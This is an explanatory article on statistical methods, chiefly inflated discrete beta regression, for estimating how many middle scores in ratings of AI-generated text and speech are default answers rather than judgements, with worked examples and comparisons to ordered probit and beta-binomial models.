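# Estimating how often raters of AI outputs choose the middle option by default, using inflated discrete beta regression

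## Why a pile of middle ratings is ambiguous

Inflated discrete beta regression is a statistical model for rating-scale answers in which people choose one option, often the middle one, more often than you would expect from a smooth spread of opinion. Taverne and Lambert (2014) proposed it for questionnaires in *Inflated Discrete Beta Regression Models for Likert and Discrete Rating Scale Outcomes*, and their worked example was where Belgians place themselves between political left and right. The model splits the people who choose the crowded option into those who would always choose it and those who might as easily have picked the option next to it. People who evaluate AI systems also get many middle scores and want to know how many are judgements, so the size of the first group matters to them too. Nobody appears to have published an application of the model to ratings of AI outputs, so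 the case for or against using it there has to rest on the statistical papers and on what survey researchers and AI evaluators have learned about raters.

In a rating study, a rater reads or listens to an item, such as a summary or a clip of synthetic speech, and picks a whole number, usually from 1 to 5. The researchers then rank the AI systems by their average ratings. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of machine-written text, describes the five-point scale as common, and *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) reports that earlier surveys of the field found it to be the most frequent choice. For synthetic speech, the average is called the mean opinion score, and *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate such speech responsibly, describes it as the dominant protocol.

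The studies can be large. *SOMOS* (Maniati, Vioni and colleagues, 2022) collected 395,318 ratings of speech from 200 synthesis systems and one human voice. Its 987 raters were crowd workers, who are paid per task through an online platform, and at least 17 of them heard each clip. More and more often, the rater is a model grader, a language model prompted to score outputs, often called an LLM judge. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found that 46% of those from 2025 used model graders and 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the model's scores against human ones.

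Howcroft and Rieser point out that averaging treats every step on the scale as the same size, so that going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 3 to 4. Averaging also treats a 3 as an opinion about the item, which is the assumption in question here.

### Four ways to get 47%

In an invented set of 1,000 ratings, 47% are at the midpoint, the central option of a scale with an odd number of points.

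| Score | Ratings | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | ████ |
| 2 | 186 | █████████ |
| 3 | 472 | ████████████████████████ |
| 4 | 186 | █████████ |
| 5 | 78 | ████ |

The simplest explanation is that nearly half the outputs were middling. Some scales define the midpoint clearly, so a 3 is as much a judgement as a 1. In the speech tests of *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), a 3 meant "Fair", with noticeable awkwardness but no major trouble understanding the content. Maniati and colleagues defined their midpoint more loosely, as "neither natural nor unnatural".

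A middle rating can also mean that the rater could not tell. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a finding that crowd workers have great difficulty assessing whether a text is useful or free of redundancy. A worker with no view must still choose a rating, and the wording of some scales encourages choosing the middle. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) had reviewers score the perceived risk of AI-written analyses from 1 to 7, with the midpoint worded "Moderate or uncertain risk", so a 4 could come from a reviewer who was sure the risk was moderate or from one who had no idea.

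Even a separate "don't know" button helps only if its answers can still be told apart from middle ratings in the final data. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) offered crowd workers five graded answers, worth 0 to 1, plus "Confusing/Cannot be decided". The researchers counted each undecided answer as two scores of 0.50, the value of "Neutral", to pull the average toward neutral. If the other two workers answered 1.00 and 0.75, a "Neutral" gives an average of 0.75 and a "Cannot be decided" gives 0.69. This penalty is defensible for a confusing item, but readers who see only the averages can't tell which kind of answer produced them.

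A third possibility is that raters did not read what they were rating. For *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019), crowd workers rated how typical sentences were from 0 to 5 and were paid a dollar per batch of 25. After inspecting the results by hand, the researchers estimated that up to 20% of the ratings were low quality, and thought these were unrelated to the sentence being rated. Other researchers try to catch the problem before the real ratings begin. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026), participants first rated a practice text, and anyone whose rating went in the wrong direction had to reconsider it.

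Finally, raters may examine an output and form a view, but still avoid the ends of the scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) calls this centrality, and gives the example of someone who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the 15 trained raters whose scores the paper analysed, one stood out for centrality. Model graders also avoid the ends, according to work reviewed in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026).

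A default answer is a score that a rater gives regardless of the item's quality, either because they did not judge it or because they fell back on a habitual option. Careless responding is answering without paying enough attention to the item, whether at random, with the same option every time or in some pattern. Compression is judging every item but shifting scores toward the middle, so the ends of the scale are underused.

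Default answering and carelessness overlap, but they are not the same. A rater who reads attentively but always clicks 3 when undecided is giving default answers without being careless. Clicking at random is careless, but it lands on 3 only a fifth of the time.

That second case deserves some stress, because it is easy to picture the bored rater as a person who clicks the middle button all afternoon. Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2021), in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, estimated where careless answers fall, using German students' answers to a questionnaire from the 2015 PISA survey and the time each answer took. On a four-point scale the shares were 14%, 34%, 41% and 11%. So careless students did lean toward the inner options, but a quarter of their answers sat at the two ends. (A four-point scale has no midpoint, so these figures can't say how many would have clicked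 a 3 out of 5.)

*When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) simulated a subtler habit called "middling", in which a careless respondent picks at random among the three central options of five. The paper describes these respondents as difficult to tell apart from attentive ones, who also choose the central options often.

The speech ratings are consistent with this. Maniati and colleagues flagged about 40% of their rating pages as suspicious on at least one check, but listeners gave every clip the same score on only 3.4% of pages, not counting a validation clip that told them what to click. The 40% probably overstates carelessness, because the check that caught the most pages looked for synthetic speech scoring about as well as the real recording or better, and an honest listener could give such scores when the synthesis is good. The 3.4% suggests that one-button clicking, the form of carelessness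 that would look most like a spike on a histogram, was rare in these ratings.

An estimate of default 3s doesn't measure carelessness, because it leaves out careless 1s and 5s and includes 3s from conscientious raters who could not decide.

Different causes can also produce identical histograms. Suppose the raters' honest opinions of 1,000 outputs would be 104 ones, 248 twos, 296 threes, 248 fours and 104 fives, but for a quarter of the outputs at each score, the raters skip the judgement and click 3. That leaves 78, 186, 222, 186 and 78 honest scores, and the 250 default answers raise the middle count to 472, giving the same histogram as above.

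Now suppose that every rater judges every output, but some soften their ratings by one step toward the middle. Of the 104 raters at each end, 26 move inward, to a 2 or a 4. Of the 248 who thought the output a 2, 88 choose 3 instead, as do 88 of the 248 who thought it a 4. The counts are again exactly 78, 186, 472, 186 and 78, but the share of default answers is now zero, compared with 25% in the first case. The share would also be zero if 472 of the outputs deserved a 3.

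### What a quarter of default 3s does to a comparison

Suppose two systems have true means of 3.2 and 4.0, meaning the averages they would get if raters judged every output. Now let a quarter of the ratings of each be default 3s. The observed means are

0.75 × 3.2 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.15

0.75 × 4.0 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.75

and the gap has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.6. The default answers add the same 0.75 to both averages, so that part cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is three quarters of the true gap. The rule is general: if a share π of the ratings of each system are default answers, the observed gap is 1 − π times the true one. It follows that ratings unrelated to the item, the kind of noise that *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* described, are not harmless just because they favour no system.

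The better system still comes out ahead, but the default answers matter even to a reader who wants only the ranking, partly because they increase the number of ratings needed. If the honest scores of each system have a standard deviation of 1, meaning they typically lie about a point from their average, then separating the two systems with the same confidence takes about 50% more ratings than it would without the default answers. This is because the default 3s reduce the gap between the systems' averages by more than they reduce the scatter.

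The share of default ratings can also differ between systems. Suppose one system writes long answers that raters tend to skip. If its true mean is 4.0 and half of its ratings are default 3s, its observed mean is 3.5. A second system with a true mean of 3.6 and only 10% default 3s has an observed mean of 3.54, so it ranks higher.

Correcting for default answers that never happened causes the opposite error, exaggerating the gap between outputs. If two outputs really earned averages of 3.15 and 3.75, an analyst who wrongly removes a quarter of the ratings as default 3s will report a gap of 0.8 instead of 0.6, a third too large. The analyst can't detect this mistake from the averages, because raters who pulled every opinion a quarter of the way toward 3 would turn 3.2 and 4.0 into 3.15 and 3.75, just as a quarter of default 3s would.

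Rater habits can change rankings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings of news summaries, which OpenAI had collected to compare 19 ways of producing them. On raw averages, a model called T5 scored highest among the machine systems. After they adjusted for how harsh each rater was and how much each kept to the middle, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Because they adjusted for both habits together, the reversal can't be attributed to middle scores alone, and they present the work as a proof of concept.

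The same data show why analysts shouldn't look only at the middle. Most of those raters leaned toward 7, the top of the scale, especially for accuracy and coherence. According to *Position*, speech scores also cluster near the top as systems improve. Taverne and Lambert's model lets the analyst put the extra probability at any one point of the scale, not just at the midpoint, where "did not judge" is the most tempting explanation.

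### What a model of the scores would have to do

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. For a five-point scale, the estimates from the histogram above are 0.078, 0.186, 0.472, 0.186 and 0.078.

A regression describes how a distribution, or often just its average, changes with predictors, which are things the analyst knows about each case. For ratings, the predictors might include which system wrote the output, the output's length, and how many items the rater had already scored that day.

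A mixture model assumes that the data came from two or more processes and that nobody recorded which process produced which answer. The overall distribution is then a weighted sum of the distributions from each process, and the weights have to be estimated. Psychologists already use mixture models on questionnaires. Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026) explain in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* that most of these models sort whole respondents into an attentive group and a careless group by the pattern of their answers over many questions. A short pattern is weak evidence of which group someone belongs to, because three 3s in a row are fairly likely from an attentive person, from someone who repeats one option, and even from someone answering at random.

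Inflated discrete beta regression is a mixture of another kind, and it can work from one score at a time. One process always yields the chosen point, here 3. The other spreads its answers over the whole scale according to graded opinion. Write π for the default rate, the model's estimate of the share of ratings that come from the first process, and s for the chance that the second process yields a 3. Then

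P(3) = π + (1 − π) × s

Taverne and Lambert define the members of the first process only as people who invariably choose that option without hesitation. On a left–right scale, this includes convinced centrists, so the formula doesn't imply that these people are inattentive. Interpreting π as the share of AI outputs that raters did not judge requires a separate argument about raters.

The formula also has two unknowns and one observed number. With 0.472 on the left, π = 0.25 and s = 0.296 fit, but so do π = 0.10 and s = 0.413, and π = 0 and s = 0.472. Collecting more ratings would measure the share of 3s more accurately, but it wouldn't show which pair is right. To recover the quarter of default answers from the scores alone, a model also has to use the 1s, 2s, 4s and 5s, together with an assumption about how graded opinion is distributed.

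## How the discrete beta model turns a hidden opinion into a scale point

Taverne and Lambert assume that graded opinion follows a beta distribution. Behind each graded rating lies an opinion that nobody observes, a number U between 0 (the worst possible) and 1 (the best possible). The beta distribution is a family of curves over that interval with two shape parameters, p and q. The height of the curve at a point u is proportional to

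u^(p − 1) × (1 − u)^(q − 1)

Raising p moves opinions toward 1, and raising q moves them toward 0. Opinions cluster together when both parameters are large and concentrate near 0 and 1 when both are below 1.

To get from an opinion to a score, the model cuts the interval into K equal slices, one per scale point, and the rater answers with the number of the slice that contains U. On a five-point scale, an opinion of 0.55 lies in the third slice, which runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so it becomes a 3. If F(u) is the cumulative distribution, meaning the probability of an opinion no higher than u, the probability of score k is

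P(Y = k) = F(k/K) − F((k − 1)/K)

Each rating has its own U, so the curve describes the opinions behind all ratings that share the same predictors. It can be wide because the raters disagree or because the outputs differ in quality.

### Centre and spread

Since p and q are awkward to interpret separately, Taverne and Lambert replace them with a mean μ and a dispersion φ:

μ = p / (p + q)

variance of U = μ(1 − μ)φ

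Opinions with mean μ vary most when every one of them is exactly 0 or 1, and their variance is then μ(1 − μ). So φ is the actual variance as a fraction of that maximum. To go back to the shape parameters:

p = μ(1/φ − 1)

q = (1 − μ)(1/φ − 1)

Take μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.2. Then 1/φ − 1 is 4, and p and q are both 2. For this curve, Beta(2, 2), the cumulative distribution is F(u) = 3u² − 2u³, which gives F(0.2) = 0.104 and F(0.4) = 0.352. So 10.4% of ratings are 1s, and 35.2 − 10.4 = 24.8% are 2s. The middle slice holds 29.6%, and the upper half mirrors the lower. (These are the shares of honest opinions in the previous section's invented example.)

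| μ | φ | Curve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | Beta(2, 2) | 10.4% | 24.8% | 29.6% | 24.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | Beta(3, 1) | 0.8% | 5.6% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 48.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | Beta(5, 5) | 2.0% | 24.7% | 46.7% | 24.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | Beta(1, 1) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 29.5% | 14.1% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 29.5% |

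Raising μ to 0.75 makes 5 the most common score. Lowering φ concentrates the ratings in the middle of the scale, while raising it first spreads them more evenly and then pushes them toward the ends.

The Beta(5, 5) row nearly reproduces the 47% of 3s that the previous section started from, without any default answers. But it puts only about 20 ratings in 1,000 at each end of the scale, compared with 78 in the invented histogram, because a smooth beta curve can't have both a tall middle and well-filled ends.

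### Letting predictors move the curve

The analyst will usually want μ and φ to depend on the system, the item or the rater. A plain sum of effects could push μ above 1, so Taverne and Lambert use the logit, the logarithm of μ/(1 − μ), which can take any value:

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

ln(φ / (1 − φ)) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + …

The x's and z's are predictors, which may be the same in both sets, and the β's and θ's are coefficients to estimate. Suppose system A has μ = 0.5, so its logit is 0, and the coefficient for system B is 1.1. Then μ/(1 − μ) is about 3 for system B, so its μ is 0.75. Adding another 1.1 to the logit would raise μ to 0.9, and adding 1.1 again would raise it to 0.96, so the same increase in the logit raises μ by less as μ approaches 1.

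In the dispersion equation, a coefficient of 0.69 would raise φ from 0.2 to 0.33, which is the change from the first row of the table to the flat row. The average score is 3 in both rows, so if vague instructions made raters scatter like this, a comparison of averages would miss it. Taverne and Lambert found effects of this kind in the Belgian survey, where older respondents were more spread out along the left–right scale and better-educated ones were less spread out.

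### Several ratings from the same person

A crowd worker usually rates many outputs, and a harsh worker marks all of them down. Taverne and Lambert treated every answer as independent and left repeated ratings for later work. Ursino and Gasparini (2018) handle repeated ratings in *A new parsimonious model for ordinal longitudinal data*. They use what they call the discretised beta distribution, which slices a beta curve as Taverne and Lambert's model does but has no spike. Ursino (2014) had already set out the distribution in a doctoral thesis, *Ordinal data*.

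They add random effects, which are personal offsets that the model assumes come from a normal distribution centred on zero. For rater i,

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + bᵢ

where bᵢ is negative for a harsh rater and positive for a lenient one. The analyst estimates how much the offsets vary. If their standard deviation is 0.7 and a typical rater has μ = 0.5 for some output, a rater one standard deviation harsher has μ = 0.33 and one equally lenient has 0.67. Offsets on the spread are possible too, for raters whose scores scatter more than other people's.

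Ursino and Gasparini used the model on 71 patients with gastric reflux and 30 healthy volunteers, who drank water and then rated their nausea, fullness and bloating from 0 to 10, immediately and again half an hour later. The patients reported more nausea and bloating than the volunteers. The per-person offsets mattered because two scores from the same person provide less information than scores from two different people.

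They also showed that the two parameters can't imitate each other. Two different beta curves cross at most twice. If two curves gave identical shares at every scale point, they would have to cross at least three times: in the lowest slice, in the highest, and somewhere between. So on a five-point scale, with enough ratings, only one pair of μ and φ fits. (This is for a model without a spike, which adds another unknown.)

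In practice, φ is harder to estimate than μ. In simulations with 100 ratings each, Ursino and Gasparini recovered μ more accurately, and they recommend using few predictors for the spread. They also advise against using the model on small samples when the scale has fewer than four options.

The two papers define φ differently. For Ursino and Gasparini, φ is a precision, equal to p + q, so Beta(2, 2) has a φ of 4 in their notation and 0.2 in Taverne and Lambert's. A positive coefficient therefore means less spread in Ursino and Gasparini's model and more in Taverne and Lambert's. This is easy to get wrong, and Ursino and Gasparini describe a positive coefficient as higher variability in their own account of the nausea scores.

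### Three other ways to model the scores

Linear regression predicts the average score as a sum of effects and treats the remaining variation as normally distributed noise. It does not account for scores being whole numbers within a fixed range. For example, the ratings in the Beta(3, 1) row have an average of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.95. A normal curve with those values puts about one rating in twelve above 5.5, although the scale ends at 5.

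Treating the steps of a rating scale as equal is common. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, examined 94 papers on human–computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordered ratings did this. They cite evidence that it can produce false differences, hide real ones and reverse which group has the higher mean. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, add that an analyst who treats the scores as plain numbers has no sure way of noticing these errors. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), collecting more data doesn't fix the problem.

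Linear regression can still be suitable for ratings. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of video captions rated from 1 to 7, the researchers expected linear and ordinal models to agree because the scores had little skew and did not bunch at the ends. They refitted their three main models as ordinal regressions to compare the results.

Ordered probit also starts from a hidden opinion, but gives it a normal distribution and estimates the boundaries between scores, called cut points, from the data. A scale with K options has K − 1 cut points. The hidden scale has no natural unit, so analysts typically fix the variance in advance, as *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) explains. In Syiem and Velloso's example, if 10% of the scores are 1s, the first cut point is at −1.28, because 10% of a standard normal distribution lies below that value.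 If another 15% are 2s, the second is at −0.67, because 25% of the distribution lies below it. Software estimates the cut points together with the effects of the predictors. Ordered logit is the same model with a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

For a single group on a five-point scale, ordered probit can reproduce any histogram exactly by adjusting its four cut points. The cut points that match the Beta(2, 2) shares are fairly evenly spaced, at −1.26, −0.38, 0.38 and 1.26. Those that match the histogram with 47.2% of 3s are −1.42, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.42, which makes the middle band 1.26 wide and its neighbours 0.79. Ordered probit therefore fits the large share of 3s by widening the range of opinions that count as a 3, which the discrete beta model can't do because its slices are equal.

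Flexible cut points take more data to estimate. Ćmiel, Nawała and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Score Distribution*, argue that small experiments with only one or two rated objects don't provide enough data for so many parameters. They describe a version from research on video quality that fixes the cut points at 1.5, 2.5 and so on, which leaves only a mean and a spread to estimate.

The extra flexibility can help with larger samples. Howcroft and Rieser simulated evaluations of machine-written text and found that ordered probit with 50 items detected real differences about as often as a linear model with 100. However, they generated the ratings from ordered probit models, which favours that method.

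Beta-binomial regression produces whole numbers differently. *A comparison of methods for the analysis of binomial proportion data* (2016) describes it as counting successes in a fixed number of trials, with a chance of success that varies according to a beta distribution. For a five-point scale, the rating could be 1 plus the number of successes in four yes-or-no trials. Even if the chance of success never varies, the random outcomes of the trials scatter the ratings. The model can therefore put at most 37.5% of ratings at 3, which happens when the chance of success is always one half. Ćmiel and colleagues report that most experiments on audio and video quality produce less scatter than this model allows. The discrete beta model has no such minimum scatter, and its Beta(5, 5) row has 46.7% of ratings in the middle.

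Taverne and Lambert's simulations give strong reason to prefer their model to linear regression, but little reason to prefer it to ordered logit. When they simulated six-point ratings from their own model, including its spike, it predicted the exact score 49.2% of the time, compared with 47.0% for ordered logit and 36.8% for linear regression. When they instead generated the scores by linear regression and rounded them, ordered logit was slightly ahead of their model, at 44.5% against 44.1%, and linear regression was last again at 39.8%.

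Ursino and Gasparini found a clearer advantage for the discretised beta model over ordered logit in one simulation. Fifty simulated men spread their answers evenly from 0 to 5, while 80% of fifty simulated women chose 2. The standard ordered logit, which shifts opinions up or down without changing their spread, fitted badly. The discretised beta model fitted well and detected the difference in spread in 98% of trials. Taverne and Lambert also let the spread vary in their ordered logit, which probably explains why they found such a small gap between the models. The gain seems to come more from modelling the spread than from the beta curve itself.

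### Equal slices and a smooth curve

The discrete beta model needs only two parameters because it makes the strong assumptions that the slices are equally wide and that opinions follow a smooth beta curve.

Raters may not divide the scale evenly. Syiem and Velloso suggest that people might move from 3 to 4 readily but reserve 5 for something exceptional. If opinions follow Beta(2, 2) and raters give a 5 only above 0.9 instead of 0.8, the share of 5s falls from 10.4% to 2.8% with no change in opinion. Because the discrete beta model assumes equal steps, fitting it to these ratings would shift μ or φ to match the missing 5s. The objection to averaging therefore applies in part to this model too, although it handles the bounds of the scale properly.

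An ordered model can show how much the bands for each score differ in width on the hidden scale. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) fitted ordered logit to invented scores from 1 to 10, given by a human and a model grader, and found some bands more than twice as wide as others (1.82 against 0.82). They caution that a wide band could have several causes, including a real threshold in quality and graders who avoid parts of the scale. An analyst planning to use bands of equal width could run the same check first, although default answers at the midpoint would also make the middle band look wide.

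The beta curve can have one hump, slope toward one end, or be U-shaped, as in the last row of the table, so it is more adaptable than the normal curve in ordered probit. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) modelled helpfulness scores from 1 to 5 given by two model graders. For some answers, one grader, Gemma-4-31B, split most of its probability between the two ends of the scale. Ordered probit suited these scores badly. When sampling concentrated on the uncertain answers, its 90% intervals contained the true value only 13–23% of the time. A U-shaped beta curve could come closer to such scores, but no beta curve can have peaks at 2 and 4 with a dip at 3.

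Ursino and Gasparini justify the single hump by arguing that a person may hesitate between neighbouring options but rarely between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". That is reasonable for one person judging one thing, but ratings of AI outputs pool many people and many outputs. A batch of half poor and half good answers can have two humps even if no rater hesitates. If the split follows a recorded variable, such as which system wrote the answer, a predictor on μ gives each group its own curve. If the source of the split was not recorded, *On finite mixtures of Discretized Beta model for ordered responses* (Simone, 2022) combines several discretised beta curves, so that opposite and intermediate opinions can form separate clusters.

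## Adding a spike at the middle or the ends

Zero-and-one-inflated beta regression is better known than Taverne and Lambert's model and has a confusingly similar name. It also adds spikes of probability to a beta curve, and several statistics packages can fit it. But it can only add spikes at the two ends of the scale, so it can't estimate how many 3s out of 5 are default answers.

### Spikes at 0 and 1

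Statisticians developed the zero-and-one-inflated model for continuous proportions, such as the share of income a household spends on food. A beta curve gives no probability to any single value, so it can't account for the exact 0s or 1s that real data often contain. Ospina and Ferrari (2011), in *A general class of zero-or-one inflated beta regression models*, handle this by adding a spike at one end. With probability a, the value is exactly 0 (or exactly 1, if the data contain 1s instead), and otherwise it comes from the beta curve. One of their examples is spending on mobile phones. The factors that affect whether people spend anything may differ from those that affect how much they spend, so the spike and the curve each have their own predictors.

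Later versions have a spike at each end. Kubinec (2022), in *Ordered Beta Regression*, writes the probabilities as

P(0) = a

P(1) = (1 − a) × b

P(between 0 and 1) = (1 − a) × (1 − b)

and the beta curve spreads the third share over the values in between.

Since the curve never produces an exact 0 or 1, every 0 belongs to one spike and every 1 to the other. Ospina and Ferrari show that an analyst can therefore fit a model with one spike in two separate steps, first a logistic regression for whether each value is at the spike, then an ordinary beta regression on the remaining values. In *Robust inference in inflated beta regression*, Queiroz and Ferrari (2026) warn that outliers can distort both steps and propose estimators that give outliers less weight.

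The invented 1,000 ratings show why this model can't estimate how many middle ratings are default answers. An analyst would first convert the scores 1 to 5 into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The 78 ones give a = 0.078, and the 78 fives give b = 78/922, or 0.085. The beta curve then covers the 472 middle ratings, all at 0.5, together with the 2s and 4s, and the model has no parameter for default answers among them.

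Kosmidis and Zeileis (2025), in *Extended-support beta regression for [0,1] responses*, prefer to call these "hurdle" models. Statisticians usually say "inflated" when they add probability to a value that the underlying distribution could already produce. By that usage, Taverne and Lambert's model is inflated, but the zero-and-one-inflated model is not.

### A spike inside the scale

Taverne and Lambert compare their model to the zero-inflated Poisson model, which statisticians use for counts such as the number of defects in a batch. A batch with no defects may come from a machine working perfectly, or from a faulty machine that happened to make no bad parts. Similarly, a 3 may come from the spike or from a graded opinion that fell in the middle slice.

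If m is the scale point with the spike, their formula is

P(Y = m) = π + (1 − π) × [F(m/K) − F((m − 1)/K)]

P(Y = k) = (1 − π) × [F(k/K) − F((k − 1)/K)] for every other point k

Take the Beta(2, 2) curve again, with a spike of π = 0.25 at the midpoint. The spike leaves 75% of the ratings to the curve:

| Score | Beta(2, 2) alone | Three quarters of it | Spike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 7.8% | 0 | 7.8% |
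| 2 | 24.8% | 18.6% | 0 | 18.6% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 24.8% | 18.6% | 0 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 7.8% | 0 | 7.8% |

The totals match the invented histogram. They also give the probability that a particular 3 is a default answer:

0.25 / 0.472 = 0.53

So slightly more than half of the 3s are defaults. The model gives every 3 with the same predictors the same 53% probability of being a default, and therefore can't tell which ones are. Deleting all the 3s would discard 222 genuine judgements along with the 250 defaults.

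A 3 is more likely to be a default when honest raters would seldom give one, so the probability depends on the quality of the output as well as on π. For a better system whose graded opinions follow Beta(3, 1), only 15.2% of honest ratings are 3s. With the same π of 0.25, the share of 3s is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.152 = 0.364, and a 3 is a default with probability 0.25/0.364, or 69%. If opinions instead follow Beta(5, 5), 46.7% of honest ratings are 3s, and the probability that a 3 is a default is 42%.

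The spike can have its own predictors, again through the logit:

ln(π / (1 − π)) = γ₀ + γ₁w₁ + γ₂w₂ + …

The w's might include the length of the output or how long the rater has been working. Suppose π is 0.25 for short answers, so the odds are one default to three graded ratings. If the coefficient for long answers is 0.69, the odds double to 2:3 and π rises to 0.40.

Some scales are crowded at the ends as well as in the middle. A five-point version with spikes at the bottom, middle and top is

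P(Y = k) = πₖ + (1 − π₁ − π₃ − π₅) × [F(k/5) − F((k − 1)/5)]

where π₂ and π₄ are zero. With π₁ = 0.05, π₃ = 0.25, π₅ = 0.10 and the Beta(2, 2) curve, the five shares are 11.2%, 14.9%, 42.8%, 14.9% and 16.2%. If predictors affect the spikes, the analyst has to link the three equations so that the spikes never add up to more than 1.

Taverne and Lambert call the extension to several spikes straightforward, but they had not tested it. The formula is easy to write down, but its parameters are harder to estimate, because three spikes plus μ and φ make five unknowns and a single five-point histogram contains only four independent shares. Even with one spike, showing that the ratings can determine π requires a separate argument.

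### Fitting the model

Analysts can't tell whether a 3 came from the spike or the curve, so they can't fit the two in separate steps, as they can with the continuous model. Taverne and Lambert estimate all the coefficients together by Bayesian methods. They start with a prior distribution, which describes which coefficient values are plausible before seeing the data, and combine it with the data to get a posterior distribution, which describes which values are plausible afterwards.

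They explore the posterior with the Metropolis algorithm. It starts with a set of coefficients, proposes a small random change, and compares how probable the observed ratings are under the old and new values. It always accepts a change that makes the ratings more probable. It accepts a change that makes them less probable only some of the time, and less often the larger the drop. This rule applies when the prior is flat, as theirs is. After many steps, the algorithm has spent most of its time at values that fit the ratings well.

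Suppose the algorithm proposes moving π from 0.25 to 0.20 for the invented ratings, with the curve held at Beta(2, 2). The share of 3s that the model predicts falls from 47.2% to 43.7%. This makes the full set of 1,000 ratings about 12 times less probable, so the algorithm accepts the move about 8% of the time. In a real analysis the curve can change too, and a narrower curve could account for some of the lost 3s, so the ratings rule out fewer values of π than this calculation suggests.

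Taverne and Lambert run the algorithm three times from different starting points. The first run starts with π equal to the whole share of answers at the crowded point, as if all of them were systematic. The second starts with almost no spike and a flat curve, and the third starts with estimates from simpler models. They discard the first 1,000 steps of each run, keep the next 1,000, and use the median of the 3,000 values as the estimate. If the three runs agree, the starting point probably didn't determine the estimate. Agreement isn't evidence that raters behave as the model assumes, because all three runs use the same model.

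Taverne and Lambert give each coefficient a uniform prior from −10 to 10, which they describe as non-informative, but a uniform prior on the logit is not uniform on π. In a model without predictors, it puts more than half of its probability on default rates below 1% or above 99%. This makes little difference with plenty of informative data, but it could affect the estimate if the study is small or the ratings provide little information about π.

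### How well it recovers a known spike

To test the method, Taverne and Lambert generated datasets from the model itself, with known coefficients, and checked how closely the estimates matched. They used 500 datasets in each setting, on scales with 6 and 11 points, with 300 or 900 answers per dataset. Four of the seven predictors were continuous and three were yes-or-no. Some of the results for the six-point scale were:

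| Coefficient | True value | Average error, 300 answers | Average error, 900 answers | Scatter of estimates, 300 answers | Scatter of estimates, 900 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike: intercept | −4.5 | −0.90 | −0.24 | 2.08 | 0.90 |
| Spike: first predictor | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Mean: intercept | −1.0 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Mean: second predictor | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
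| Dispersion: intercept | −3.0 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.47 |

The scatter is the standard deviation of the estimates across the 500 datasets. The model estimated effects on the mean well even with 300 answers, but its estimates of the spike were much less reliable. Results on the 11-point scale were similar, with the spike's intercept off by −0.81 at 300 answers and −0.25 at 900.

The error in the intercept somewhat exaggerates the problem. The intercept is the logit of π when every predictor is zero, but the continuous predictors in these simulations averaged 3, with a standard deviation of 1. The intercept therefore describes a person three standard deviations below average on four predictors at once, and such people would almost never appear in the data. For more typical people, errors in the other coefficients partly cancel the error in the intercept. For someone with average values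 on every predictor, the true π on the six-point scale is 8.7%, and the average estimates from 300 answers give 5.8%, which is still a third too low.

The small number of systematic answers probably explains much of this. In a dataset of 300, only about 40 answers came from the spike, and the model had to estimate eight spike coefficients without labels identifying those answers. A study of AI outputs with thousands of ratings and one or two predictors for the spike would have more data for each coefficient.

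The spike also improved predictions a little. On data with a spike, the model predicted about two percentage points more answers exactly than ordered logit did on the six-point scale, and 32.4% against 30.4% on the 11-point scale. The gain was clearer when Taverne and Lambert used each model to produce a set of scores that should contain the answer 95% of the time. On the six-point scale, their model's sets covered 55% of the scale on average, compared with 77% for ordered logit, and contained the answer 94.1% of the time. A set could be split, for example into "1 or 2, or else 5", if the model predicted either a graded answer near the bottom or a systematic 5. This happened for 34.6% of predictions on data with a spike and for 0.1% on six-point data from a rounded linear regression. Taverne and Lambert suggest that many split sets may be a sign of systematic choosers.

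Taverne and Lambert generated all the datasets with a spike from the model they were testing, so these results show how well the method works when the model is true. None of the simulated people softened their opinions toward the middle, for example, or divided the scale unevenly. The published results for data without a spike cover predictions but not the estimates of π. An analyst worried about false positives would most want those estimates, because they would show whether the model detects default answers when there are none.

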